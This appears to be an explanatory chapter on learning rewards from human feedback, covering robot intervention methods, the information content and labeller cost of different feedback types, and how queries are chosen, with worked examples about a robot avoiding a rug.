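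DPO still relies on the assumptions of reward learning, because it fits a Bradley–Terry model in which the policy implicitly defines the reward. Developers also lose the advantages of a separate reward model, such as being able to test it by itself. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of human comparisons made before training, as did the version of the Pong experiment that went wrong. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight drop in performance late in one training run and left open whether the model had begun to exploit errors in its implied reward.

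## What does the agent learn when an expert takes over the controls?

A labeller who rates or compares clips judges behaviour that has already happened, but an expert who watches a robot live can take over before it breaks something, steer it out of trouble and hand back control. Suppose the owner follows the rug robot with a joystick. When the robot takes one step towards the rug, the owner takes over, backs it up and drives it round the edge.

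When an expert takes over the controls, the agent learns three things. First, it was on a bad course, since the expert would otherwise have left it alone. Second, the expert's action was better than the one the agent was about to take. The agent couldn't learn this from a stop command. Third, the steps the expert didn't interrupt were acceptable.

Interactive imitation learning uses only the better action that the expert provides. In DAgger, the robot acts under its own policy, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and the policy is trained to copy them. This reduces the compounding errors of plain imitation, because the examples come from situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. Labelling each state is awkward in driving or robotics, so a variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert take over and trains the policy to copy what the expert does. Luo, Dong and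 colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that such methods assume a nearly perfect expert and give the robot no way to surpass that expert.

### Interventions as training data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined interventions with reinforcement learning so that a robot could improve on its teacher. Their system, HIL-SERL, takes its reward from a success detector, a classifier that the team trains for each task on labelled examples. A person also demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times before training starts. The system then repeats four operations:

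1. The robot acts under its current policy. The success detector gives a positive reward when the task is complete and zero at every other step.
2. The expert watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and twists in every direction.
3. The program stores every step. It also adds the expert's steps to a separate collection that holds the demonstrations.
4. The program trains on equal numbers of steps from the two collections. It adjusts a critic, a network that estimates action values, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates.

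The robot can abandon the expert's method if it finds a quicker one, because the critic's estimates depend on the success that actions lead to.

The team tested HIL-SERL on tasks that included flipping an object in a pan, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, passing objects between two arms, and assembling a timing belt, a car dashboard, a computer motherboard and an IKEA shelf. After 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training, the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the tasks. Their success rate was on average twice that of robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. The team found that interventions were crucial for tasks that a robot can hardly learn from scratch.

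Interventions add data to this system but don't change its reward. Suppose the rug robot's detector gives it 1 point for arriving, whichever path it took, and the discount factor is 0.98. The short path across the rug takes 4 steps and is worth 0.98⁴, or about 0.92. The long path round it takes 6 steps and is worth 0.98⁶, or about 0.89. If the owner always takes over after one step towards the rug and backs the robot up, that run takes 8 steps and is worth about 0.85, so the robot learns to go round. But if training continues after the owner has left, the robot may discover the short path and switch to it.

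### Interventions as the reward

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) needs no success detector. The program gives the agent −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step. A robot that is supposed to avoid a rug gets −1 if it heads for the rug and triggers one intervention, and 0 if it goes around it. A robot that stood still would also get 0 if the owner didn't intervene, so the owner has to intervene when the robot dawdles too.

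Luo and colleagues designed RLIF for experts who can recognise a mistake but can't correct it well. In their example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one trained to avoid interventions learns to stay out of such situations.

The method works even if the expert controls the agent poorly, as long as the expert is more likely to intervene when the agent is doing badly. Luo and colleagues simulated experts who acted under one policy, which could be poor, and judged the agent with a separate estimate of action values, which could be much better. Whenever the expert's action scored higher than the agent's by a set margin on that estimate, the expert took over with a high probability, such as 95%. They also tested experts who intervened at random. If the owner took over at random on 10% of steps,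 the rug robot's expected reward would be −0.4 on the short path and −0.6 on the long one, so it would learn only to finish quickly.

RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best DAgger variants in simulation, and its lead was larger with weaker experts. It also worked on a real robot with a human expert. However, the simulated experts applied the same rule throughout training, whereas people's standards change as an agent improves. The agent also receives no penalty for a mistake that the expert overlooks.

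### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

A success detector can reward a mistake if the expert repairs the damage. Suppose the rug robot wedges itself behind a chair, the owner steers it out, and it reaches the far side 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the critic may assign driving behind the chair a value of 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, even though the move would have had a value of zero without the owner's help.

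In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found inflated values of this kind in HIL-SERL on all five of their tasks. Their method, PACT, looks for the bad stretch before each intervention. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. A bad stretch begins where this estimate drops noticeably within four steps.

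PACT then compares the critic's values for the robot's action and the expert's action at the moment of the intervention. The expert has just rejected the robot's action, so the critic should rate the expert's action higher. If it doesn't, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets for the bad stretch, with smaller subtractions for earlier steps. For example, if the critic gives 0.6 to the robot's action and 0.5 to the expert's, PACT subtracts 0.1 at the end of the stretch, 0.022 halfway through and 0.005 at the start, where the link to the intervention is least certain. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the expert's action and away from the robot's.

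Average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. HIL-SERL did far worse here than in its developers' own tests, but the robot, tasks and operators were different.

On the bad stretches, PACT's critic underestimated the runs' actual returns by 0.04 to 0.15, while HIL-SERL's overestimated them by 0.02 to 0.11. Those returns include the expert's rescue, though, so PACT's lower estimates may be closer to what the robot could have earned alone. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also changes the critic, by shaping its estimates around the expert's actions.

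In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) use a fixed rule instead of searching for the bad stretch. They penalise the three steps before an intervention by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest penalty on the latest step. These penalties are small compared with the 10 points for a success, and they apply only to the first two interventions in a run.

The robot starts from a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations. The program freezes this policy and trains a second one to add corrections to its actions. If the frozen policy would move the arm 2 mm to the right and the expert moves it 1 mm to the left, the program trains the second policy to add 3 mm to the left. On a task in which the robot routes a cable around an obstacle and plugs it in, success rose from 70% to 100% with three cameras and from 46% to 88% with two. HIL-SERL never completed the task with either camera setup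 within the 45 minutes of training.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also removed parts of the system on their easiest task, inserting a peg. Without the penalties, success reached 92% after 30 minutes instead of 100% after 8. Without training on the expert's actions, it reached only 20%. The expert's actions therefore mattered much more than the timing of the interventions, whereas RLIF relies on the timing. But a skilled operator can steer a robot arm precisely, and half an hour gives a robot little time to find good actions by itself.

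### Clumsy interventions

Copying an expert's actions can do harm if the expert steers badly. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an intervention as a comparison, assuming that the expert's action was better than the robot's but not necessarily the best. The method moves the policy towards the expert's action and away from the robot's, with a weight that depends on the state.

During training, the target for this weight is 0.5 if the critic gives the expert's action and the robot's current one the same score. The target rises to 0.62 if the expert's action scores 0.5 higher and falls to 0.38 if it scores 0.5 lower. In states where the robot acted without an intervention, the program pushes the weight towards zero, treating the lack of intervention as a sign that the robot needs no guidance there.

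After training with OHP-RL, a robot arm pressed a bell in 100% of tests, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. HIL-SERL scored 98%, 36% and 16% on the same tasks. SiLRI, which partly imitates the expert, almost matched OHP-RL on the sandbag with 66%. When the operator steered the robot only to a safe area, without helping it with the task, SiLRI fell to 30% and OHP-RL to 52%. OHP-RL was more robust, but it still benefited from good steering.

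Humanoid robots are much harder to steer well. In *ROVE* (2026), the operator controls a humanoid's body and hands through motion capture while watching through a headset. Even skilled operators begin an intervention hesitantly, because their posture doesn't quite match the robot's and they can't feel what it touches. A policy trained to copy every intervention did worse than the policy it started from, which had learned only from demonstrations.

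The researchers therefore separate this adjustment period from the recovery that follows. They subtract 1 point per step, 500 points for a failure, and 500 points when the operator has adjusted and begins to make progress, so the hesitant movements count as part of the failure. In one version of the system, moving this last penalty to the start of the intervention reduced success from 65% to 50%.

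*ROVE* also trains its critic to give more weight to the better outcomes in mixed data. Suppose half the runs through some state return −20 and the other half −520. An ordinary critic would learn the average, −270. If outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the critic learns −70, which better reflects what a competent recovery could achieve. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster, though each rate comes from only 20 or 30 tests.

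### Predicting the next intervention

Most of these methods use an intervention to learn about the steps around it. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the next intervention. Its system, WHIRL, controls a robot hand with 16 joints. The operator takes over by pressing a foot pedal, and the model learns from every step, with or without an intervention, how likely the operator is to press it next. The policy gets a lower score for actions that make this more likely. For example, a grip with a 50% chance of an intervention scores 0.18 lower than an otherwise equal grip with a 5% chance.

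Yin and colleagues keep this prediction out of the reward, unlike RLIF and Res-HIL. They argue that an operator's decisions reflect habit and attention as well as danger, and that a penalty in the reward would spread to the estimated value of every earlier step. They didn't test the two designs against each other.

On five tasks, WHIRL succeeded 17 to 30 percentage points more often than a similar system without the prediction model. On the drawer-opening task, the share of steps under human control late in training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. The evidence is thin because one operator, who knew which method was running, trained each system once per task.

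The operator's instructions also limit what the model can learn when the operator doesn't intervene. The operator was to take over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object. A step without an intervention therefore showed only that the operator saw neither problem, and the robot could still have been doing the task badly. The researchers warn that a more cautious or more relaxed operator might require recalibration.

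### Who has to keep watching?

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person spend four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari games and blocking actions that would have led to disaster. They then trained a model to imitate these decisions and take over the blocking. When the disasters were of a simple kind, the system prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed because it forgot how to avoid them.

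Saunders and colleagues estimated that their system would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. One reason is that the model needs examples of disasters, which may be rare. If it needs 500, a person has to watch for about 4 hours when the agent attempts one every 30 seconds, but for 500 hours when it attempts one every hour.

In robot training today, most of the labour goes into getting the robot unstuck, according to Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*. With HIL-SERL, their operators controlled the arm for 34.3% of all steps. UniIntervene takes over much of this work. It uses an estimate V of the robot's progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion, which the researchers train beforehand on recorded successes and failures. From the last eight steps, the program computes a risk:

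risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9^i × (0.005 − progress made i steps ago)

A robot stuck at V = 0.3 for eight steps has a risk of 0.02, while one that gains 0.005 per step has a risk of zero. Because the sum covers several steps, a brief setback while the robot adjusts its grip counts for less than a long stall. When the predicted risk is too high, the program searches stored runs for a similar situation and a better state that the robot reached later in the same run. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards such a state. The human operator can still step in if this fails.

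The share of steps under human control fell to 14.6%, 57% less than with HIL-SERL. Average success on five tasks rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 8.6%. With 20 tests per task, that is 7 more successes in 100 attempts, which could be chance.

UniIntervene's models stay fixed while the robot improves, so they may help too much or in the wrong places. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a scheduler while the robot is training. The scheduler chooses between the robot's policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that combines simple movements and gripper commands. It loses a few points for using the controller or the program. At regular intervals, the robot has to work without automated help, so that the scheduler has up-to-date evidence of what the robot can do alone.

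| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The original UniIntervene also saved labour in these tests, but it no longer had an advantage in success rate. The amount of labour saved depends heavily on the circumstances. In the whiteboard-wiping task with HIL-SERL, operators controlled 30.5% of steps in the first study and 63.1% in the second.

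UniIntervene++ mostly automates human help rather than removing the need for it. During training, the robot still received help on 56% of steps, almost all of it automated. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. The saving in human supervision therefore depends on having a suitable program for each new task.

### Who still has to define success?

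Almost all the recent systems use interventions alongside a reward that someone had to define:

| Method | What the program does with an intervention | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the expert's actions | None |
| RLIF | Penalises the step before it | None |
| HIL-SERL | Adds the expert's steps to the training data | Success detector |
| PACT | Lowers the value of the bad stretch and favours the expert's action | Success at the end of the run |
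| Res-HIL | Penalises the steps before it and learns the expert's correction | Points for success and failure |
| OHP-RL | Favours the expert's action over the robot's | Success detector |
| ROVE | Counts the operator's adjustment period as failure | Points for success, failure and time |
| WHIRL | Learns to predict and avoid the next one | Success or no success |
| UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ | Train the policy on human and automated corrections | Success or no success |

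Mo and colleagues tested what happens without such a reward. HACO, a method that learns from interventions alone, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of tests on their three tasks. Their own method's success rate on the bell task fell from 100% to 34% when they removed reinforcement learning. They didn't test RLIF, whose penalty might have worked better.

A success detector is much easier to specify than a reward for every movement, but the robot's cameras have to show whether it has succeeded. Mo and colleagues found that robots learned less reliably when success could take many forms or was hard to recognise. A detector also gives the robot little information about how to do the task. When they trained a robot without the expert's preferences to press the bell, it often moved sideways near the button, which risked tipping the bell over.

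Iavorskaia and colleagues saw a similar shortcut when a robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but in 16% of tests it pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. Res-HIL, which also learned from the expert's actions, followed the correct order in every test.

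## How much does each kind of answer tell the agent, and what does it cost the person?

In an hour, an operator supervising a robot arm can take over a few dozen times, while a labeller can compare several hundred pairs of clips. To choose between them, a designer needs to know how much the agent learns from each answer and how much effort each answer takes. Information theory provides a measure of learning. Effort is harder to measure, because a minute of talking and a minute of comparing videos may tire people very differently.

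### Information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain the program is about the reward. If the program gives each candidate reward R a probability P(R), the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ P(R) × log₂ P(R)

Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and 1,024 have 10 bits. An answer that rules out half of the equally likely candidates therefore gives the program 1 bit of information.

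The program doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible answers c. The result is the expected information gain:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(c) × H(after c)

In the rug example, the program starts with two equally likely penalties, 0 and 3 points per cell, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the owner picks the long path in a comparison, the probability of the larger penalty rises to 89% and the entropy falls to 0.49 bits. If the owner picks the short path, that probability falls to 2% and the entropy to 0.14 bits. The program assigns a 55% probability to the owner picking the long path, so the average entropy after the answer is 0.34 bits and the expected information gain is 0.66 bits.

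Giving the owner a chance to stop the robot has an expected information gain of only 0.15 bits. A stop would leave 0.03 bits of uncertainty, but the program calculates only a 13% chance of one. If the owner does nothing, 0.98 bits remain.

The same calculation gives 0.57 bits for a demonstration and 0.30 for the choice between "Avoid the rug" and "Cross the room". The demonstration has three possible outcomes, but it is expected to reveal less than the earlier comparison because one of them, the path that clips the rug, is a plausible choice under either penalty. Programs also use expected information gain to decide which question to ask next.

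### Why answers fall short of their ceiling

An answer conveys at most log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of possible answers. A ranking of k clips has k! possible orders, so it conveys at most log₂(k!) bits.

| Answer | Possible answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two clips | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison with a button for ties | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Ranking of three clips | 6 | 2.58 bits |
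| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| Ranking of five clips | 120 | 6.91 bits |

A ranking of five clips gives the order of all ten pairs but conveys less than 10 bits, because the order of some pairs follows from others. If the labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C.

An answer gives the maximum possible information only if the program assigns equal probability to every answer and the true reward fully determines the labeller's answer, but real labellers are less consistent. The expected information gain is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the reward were known, which is due to the labeller's noise. For the rug comparison, this is 0.99 − 0.33 = 0.66 bits.

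If a labeller presses the wrong key just 5% of the time, the most information a comparison can provide falls from 1 bit to 0.71 bits. Christiano and colleagues in effect assumed this error rate even for the most obvious pairs.

Ratings lose more information. If a labeller is equally likely to give a clip the right score or either neighbouring one, the noise removes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Ignoring the ends of the scale, this lowers the maximum for a ten-point rating from 3.32 bits to 1.74. A perfectly consistent labeller who only gives scores of 6, 7 or 8 conveys at most 1.58 bits per rating. The information in any answer is also limited by how uncertain the program still is. If it has narrowed the rug penalty to two equally likely values, even a flawless ranking of five paths provides at most 1 bit.

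### Information per minute

Dividing the expected gain by the time an answer takes gives a rate. The times in this table are assumptions, chosen for illustration.

| Answer about the rug | Expected gain | Assumed time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.66 bits | 5 seconds | 8.0 bits per minute |
| Sentence | 0.30 bits | 3 seconds | 6.0 bits per minute |
| Chance to stop the robot | 0.15 bits | 2 seconds | 4.4 bits per minute |
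| Demonstration | 0.57 bits | 30 seconds | 1.1 bits per minute |

The stop looks better if the owner will be in the room watching the robot anyway, because it then takes almost no extra time. Having to learn to use a joystick first makes the demonstration look worse.

These rates apply only to the first answer. Once the owner has picked the long path, asking them to judge the same pair again is expected to gain 0.33 bits, half as much as the first time. So if the questions overlap, the program can learn slowly even when the labeller answers quickly.

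Each good-or-bad rating or comparison that White and colleagues collected could convey at most 1 bit. Participants gave ratings faster than comparisons, so ratings could convey up to 14 bits a minute and comparisons up to 8.7, which is consistent with the good results the researchers got from ratings. But these limits don't account for errors, which may be more common in one format than in the other.

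### Long clips or short ones?

A designer who asks for comparisons also has to choose how long the clips are. Longer clips make differences easier to see but take longer to watch. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.2 points more per step than another, the program initially gives each an equal chance of being the better one, and β is 1. Suppose also that the labeller needs 3 seconds to get oriented, and the two clips play side by side at 10 steps a second.

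| Clip length | Chance of the right answer | Information per answer | Time per answer | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 73% | 0.16 bits | 3.5 seconds | 2.7 bits |
| 25 steps | 99% | 0.94 bits | 5.5 seconds | 10.3 bits |
| 50 steps | Almost 100% | 1.00 bits | 8 seconds | 7.5 bits |
| 100 steps | Almost 100% | 1.00 bits | 13 seconds | 4.6 bits |

With very short clips, the labeller spends most of the time getting oriented and often answers wrongly. Beyond 25 steps, answers are so reliable that watching for longer adds almost nothing. Other assumptions would change the best length, but it would usually still fall between very short and very long. Christiano and colleagues made a similar compromise, using clips of 1 to 2 seconds.

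Long clips also make credit assignment harder, which the table doesn't show. If a 50-step clip contains one mistake, finding it takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, which means at least six yes-or-no answers. In a 5-step clip it takes 2.3 bits, or at least three answers. But a short clip can leave out the consequences of a mistake. For example, the rug robot's first step looks harmless to anyone who can't see where the robot is going.

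A labeller could instead watch a long clip and point to the part that matters. Jeon and colleagues' formula treats this answer as a choice among all the stretches of a given length in a run. A 50-step run contains 46 stretches of five steps, so picking the best one can convey up to 5.5 bits. The program learns which steps to credit from a labeller who has seen them in context.

### One demonstration against every comparison

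In a grid world described by Jeon and colleagues, one demonstration rules out more candidate rewards than one comparison. The program has to learn how the person feels about walking on a rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Both paths in the comparison end at the goal, so the answer only rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug. The person giving the demonstration could also have grazed the rug or never reached the goal, and choosing not to rules out rewards that favour a dirty rug or penalise reaching the goal.

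However, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that, when answers are unlimited, comparisons are more informative than every other kind of answer it covers, including stops. The two findings are compatible because they concern different amounts of data. An error-free demonstration shows that the action chosen at each step was at least as good as each alternative. In a grid with four possible moves, a 6-step demonstration provides up to 18 such facts, while a comparison provides one. But all 18 are about the best path, so once the program has seen the best path from every starting point, more demonstrations add no information, while comparisons still can.

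The researchers also measured how the balance changes with the number of answers, using a small grid with two features. Each candidate reward was a point in a disk, and they calculated what share of the disk remained possible after 1 to 20 randomly chosen answers, repeating this 100 times for each number of answers. Demonstrations left the smallest share throughout. Comparisons left a much larger share at first, but almost as small a share by 15 to 20 answers. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier, with many rewards still possible. A stop only compares continuing a run with standing still at some point along it, so it gives no information about places the run never visits.

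The proofs assume a teacher who makes no mistakes and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They also require at least one comparison whose answer doesn't follow from the other kind of feedback. In the rug calculation, which had a fallible owner and only one unknown, the comparison did better even for a single answer. A demonstration's early lead therefore depends on the program having several things to learn and on the demonstrator performing the task well.

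The situations the questions cover also matter. In a second set of grids, some of which contained lava, the researchers picked answers at random and found that the robot learned a better reward from stops than from comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons missed the most important part of the reward.

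More answers can't make up for an environment that lacks the relevant situation. An owner whose room has no rug could answer any number of questions without teaching the robot anything about rugs. The paper proves that if a second environment allows trajectories to differ in ways the first doesn't, answers in the second can rule out some wrong rewards that unlimited answers in the first can't. An algorithm that picked the most useful lava grids needed an average of 5.5 grids to teach by demonstration and 12 to teach by stops.

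### Six kinds of answer in ten environments

Counting bits or ruling out rewards doesn't show how well an agent will perform after training. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained agents on six kinds of simulated answer in ten environments. Six of the environments involved simulated bodies that walk, hop or swim, three involved driving in traffic, and one involved a robot arm. For each environment, a program generated 10,000 answers of each kind:

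- **Ratings** scored a clip from 1 to 10, by dividing the range of returns into ten equal bands.
- **Comparisons** picked the clip with the higher return and left out pairs that were nearly tied.
- **Demonstrations** came from the best of four agents trained on the true reward.
- **Corrections** paired a clip with a better one that an expert agent produced from the same starting point.
- **Descriptions** gave the average reward for a cluster of similar states and actions.
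- **Descriptive preferences** picked the better of two such clusters.

The clips were up to 50 steps long. The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each kind of answer and trained agents on it. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best agents, though demonstrations did best with the swimming robot. Across the environments, other kinds of answer matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training on human feedback. In three environments, some kinds of answer produced agents as good as the experts. With the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant robot, agents trained on any kind of answer did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

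Equal numbers of answers don't contain equal amounts of information. The 10,000 comparisons could convey at most 10,000 bits, while the ratings could convey about 33,000. Each description was an exact number, so it had no such limit. But the amount of information can't fully explain the results, because descriptive preferences did well with at most 1 bit each. It probably helped that each one was about a single kind of step, so the program didn't have to divide the credit among 50 steps. It would be hard to get the same answers from people, who would have to judge thousands of clusters of joint angles and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

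The researchers then added noise to the rewards behind the answers. Descriptions were the most robust to it. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost the most similarity to the true reward, while those learned from demonstrations started out less similar but changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise mostly affected pairs of similar quality, so the reward model learned more from clear differences. However, making the noise equal across formats is difficult. For demonstrations, the program altered the recorded states and actions, whereas a clumsy person would have taken different actions and reached different states.

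When the researchers reduced the number of answers, comparisons lost less of their usefulness than ratings and descriptions did. The ranking from the 10,000-answer experiments is therefore not a reliable guide for a team that can collect only a few hundred. The test may have understated how useful ratings and descriptions are with fewer answers, because the researchers sampled the original answers without recalculating the rating bands or the clusters.

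A learned reward that closely matched the true one didn't reliably produce a good agent. For Ant, the match was close but the agents did poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the agents performed almost as well as the experts even though the match was weak, particularly with demonstrations. Potential shaping may explain the humanoid result, because it changes the reward at individual steps but not the best policy. A close match can also produce a poor agent if the reward is accurate on recorded behaviour but wrong about something the agent discovers during training. To find out which kind of answer works best, a team therefore has to train agents and watch what they do.

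### When comparisons wear people out

Unlike simulated labellers, people get tired. The 2024 survey by Metz and colleagues lists exhaustion among the factors that affect a person's answers, so a rate measured in the first five minutes may not hold for an hour. For people with limited movement, the effort required can limit which kinds of answer they can give.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis how they wanted an assistive robot to behave. The participants watched recordings of a wheeled robot with an arm as it fetched things in a kitchen. They expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person used three methods, in varying order:

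| Method | What the person did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose settings for seven situations | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| Comparisons | Chose between pairs of settings, 153 in all | Stopped at 30 minutes, after about 41 pairs |
| Free comments | Spoke or typed their reactions | 6 minutes 16 seconds |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, roughly ten times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed. At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. The 41 answers could convey at most 41 bits in half an hour, or 1.4 bits a minute. The questionnaire's speed questions alone, which offered three levels in each of seven situations, could convey up to 11 bits in just over 4 minutes, or 2.7 bits a minute.

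Shankar and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Participants rated free comments better than comparisons on every scale. Free comments took 50% longer than the settings questionnaire, but participants rated them as less mentally and physically demanding, so time alone is a poor measure of burden.

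Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the settings questionnaire. The researchers attribute this to one participant who had just finished the comparisons and was still exhausted. The study had only ten participants, and without this one, comments scored better on these scales too.

Comments require more work from the program. The researchers used a language model to sort each person's remarks into categories from occupational therapy, such as physical limitations and habits. The model then wrote a default setting with exceptions and turned these into yes-or-no decision rules for the robot. For example, if a user found the robot frightening, a rule might slow it down whenever it approached. Participants and three occupational therapists rated the rules favourably.

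The study shows that commenting was easier, but not that it led to better robot behaviour, because nobody finished the comparisons and the researchers couldn't compare the final policies. The comparison method was also unusually demanding because it covered every pair. The researchers chose this method to allow for preferences that don't form a simple order. For example, a user might prefer fast robots to slow ones and quiet robots to talkative ones, but be startled by one that is both fast and quiet. A program that selected its pairs carefully would have needed fewer answers, though at 44 seconds each, even 50 would take more than half an hour.

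### Comparing groups of clips

People can give the agent more information with each judgement by comparing whole groups of clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that arranges an agent's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The labeller selects two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program then turns the answer into preferences between pairs of clips. For groups of eight and six clips, it uses 8 pairs rather than all 48, because agents trained on every possible pair often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

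Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried to teach a one-legged robot to hop to the right, spending 21 minutes with this tool and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. With groups, they produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of their preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The resulting agents scored 1,043 on average with groups and 648 with single pairs, but with ten people this difference could be due to chance.

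The participants rated the group tool as more efficient and more useful, and the pairwise tool as easier to use. One person, whose agents were among the best with either tool, said that comparing single pairs was quick and less mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues conclude that the group tool suits trained, attentive users and works best with fewer than 200 behaviours at a time.

The 86.7% probably overstates the gain in information. Choosing between two groups of eight clips produces eight preferences, but the choice conveys at most 1 bit. The labeller conveys more only by deciding which clips go in each group. The researchers' simulations support this. They gave simulated labellers the same number of preferences and scored the agents on a common scale. The agents averaged 0.582 with single pairs, −0.003 when the program picked the groups, and 0.920 when the labeller picked them.

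Letting the program choose the groups therefore helped only by producing more preferences. Letting the labeller choose may also have made each preference more useful, but the evidence for this is weaker because the gap between 0.920 and 0.582 was not statistically significant. The simulated labeller chose groups using the clips' true returns, which a person would have to judge by eye.

### Naming what the agent is doing

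Comparisons work less well when a person wants the agent to learn many different behaviours. If someone wants a football robot to run, kick and jump, it makes little sense to ask whether a good kick is better than a good jump. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), the labeller names the behaviour in each clip or marks it as irrelevant. The agent then gets a reward for behaviour that the program recognises as one of the named kinds.

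With 16 kinds of behaviour and an "irrelevant" button, a label can convey up to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, while a comparison still conveys at most 1 bit. Hussonnois and colleagues make a related argument about the chance that a query is useful. For comparisons, they assume that the program first picks a kind of behaviour and then asks which of two clips is a better example of it. The chance that such a question reveals anything about a relevant behaviour is inversely proportional to the number of kinds, whereas the chance for a label doesn't depend on that number.

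The test used a simulated circular room, where each kind of behaviour meant travelling to a different sector. The number of target sectors ranged from 2 to 16, and a simulated labeller gave 1,400 answers. With four or more sectors, agents trained on comparisons covered them much less well, while agents trained on labels still covered all of them fairly evenly.

Labels convey much less information if most clips are irrelevant. With a simulated hopping robot, only 2% of randomly chosen clips showed any of the four behaviours the researchers wanted. Nearly every label was therefore predictable, and a label conveyed at most 0.18 bits on average. As with stops, the informative answer was rare. The researchers therefore had the program look for clips that seemed relevant, which raised the share to more than half. At exactly half, with the four behaviours equally common, that maximum is 2 bits.

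A label also doesn't record how well the agent performed. A stumbling run and a smooth one may both count as "running", and only a comparison or a rating would distinguish them. Most of the evidence for labels comes from simulated answers. In the one test with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels for four sectors of the circular room in about 20 minutes. They gave about 20 labels a minute, which together carry at most 46 bits. They could work that fast partly because each clip was a single picture of the agent's path. A video of a walking robot would take longer to judge.

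## Which questions should the agent ask?

A training program can generate far more pairs of clips than anyone has time to compare, and most of them would teach the agent little. Active learning methods try to select the queries that would help most. Choosing at random instead takes almost no computation and is often hard to beat.

### Four rules for choosing a query

The system that Christiano and colleagues built favours pairs on which its reward models disagree. Suppose three models predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the owner prefers the long path. At least two of them must be wrong, so the owner's answer will help to correct them. If all three predict 50%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the models agree, so an answer would do little to improve them.

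Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, measure disagreement by how far each model's prediction Pᵢ lies from the average prediction P̄:

disagreement = (1/m) × Σᵢ Σ_c Pᵢ(c) × log₂(Pᵢ(c) / P̄(c))

Here m is the number of models and c runs over the possible answers. The first set of predictions scores 0.35 bits and the second scores zero. If each model is equally likely to be right, the score is also the expected information gain about which one is right.

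A second rule, volume removal, comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. The program gives every candidate reward a weight, and an answer shrinks the weights of candidates that made it unlikely. The volume that answer c removes is the total weight lost:

removed(c) = Σ P(R) × (1 − P(c | R))

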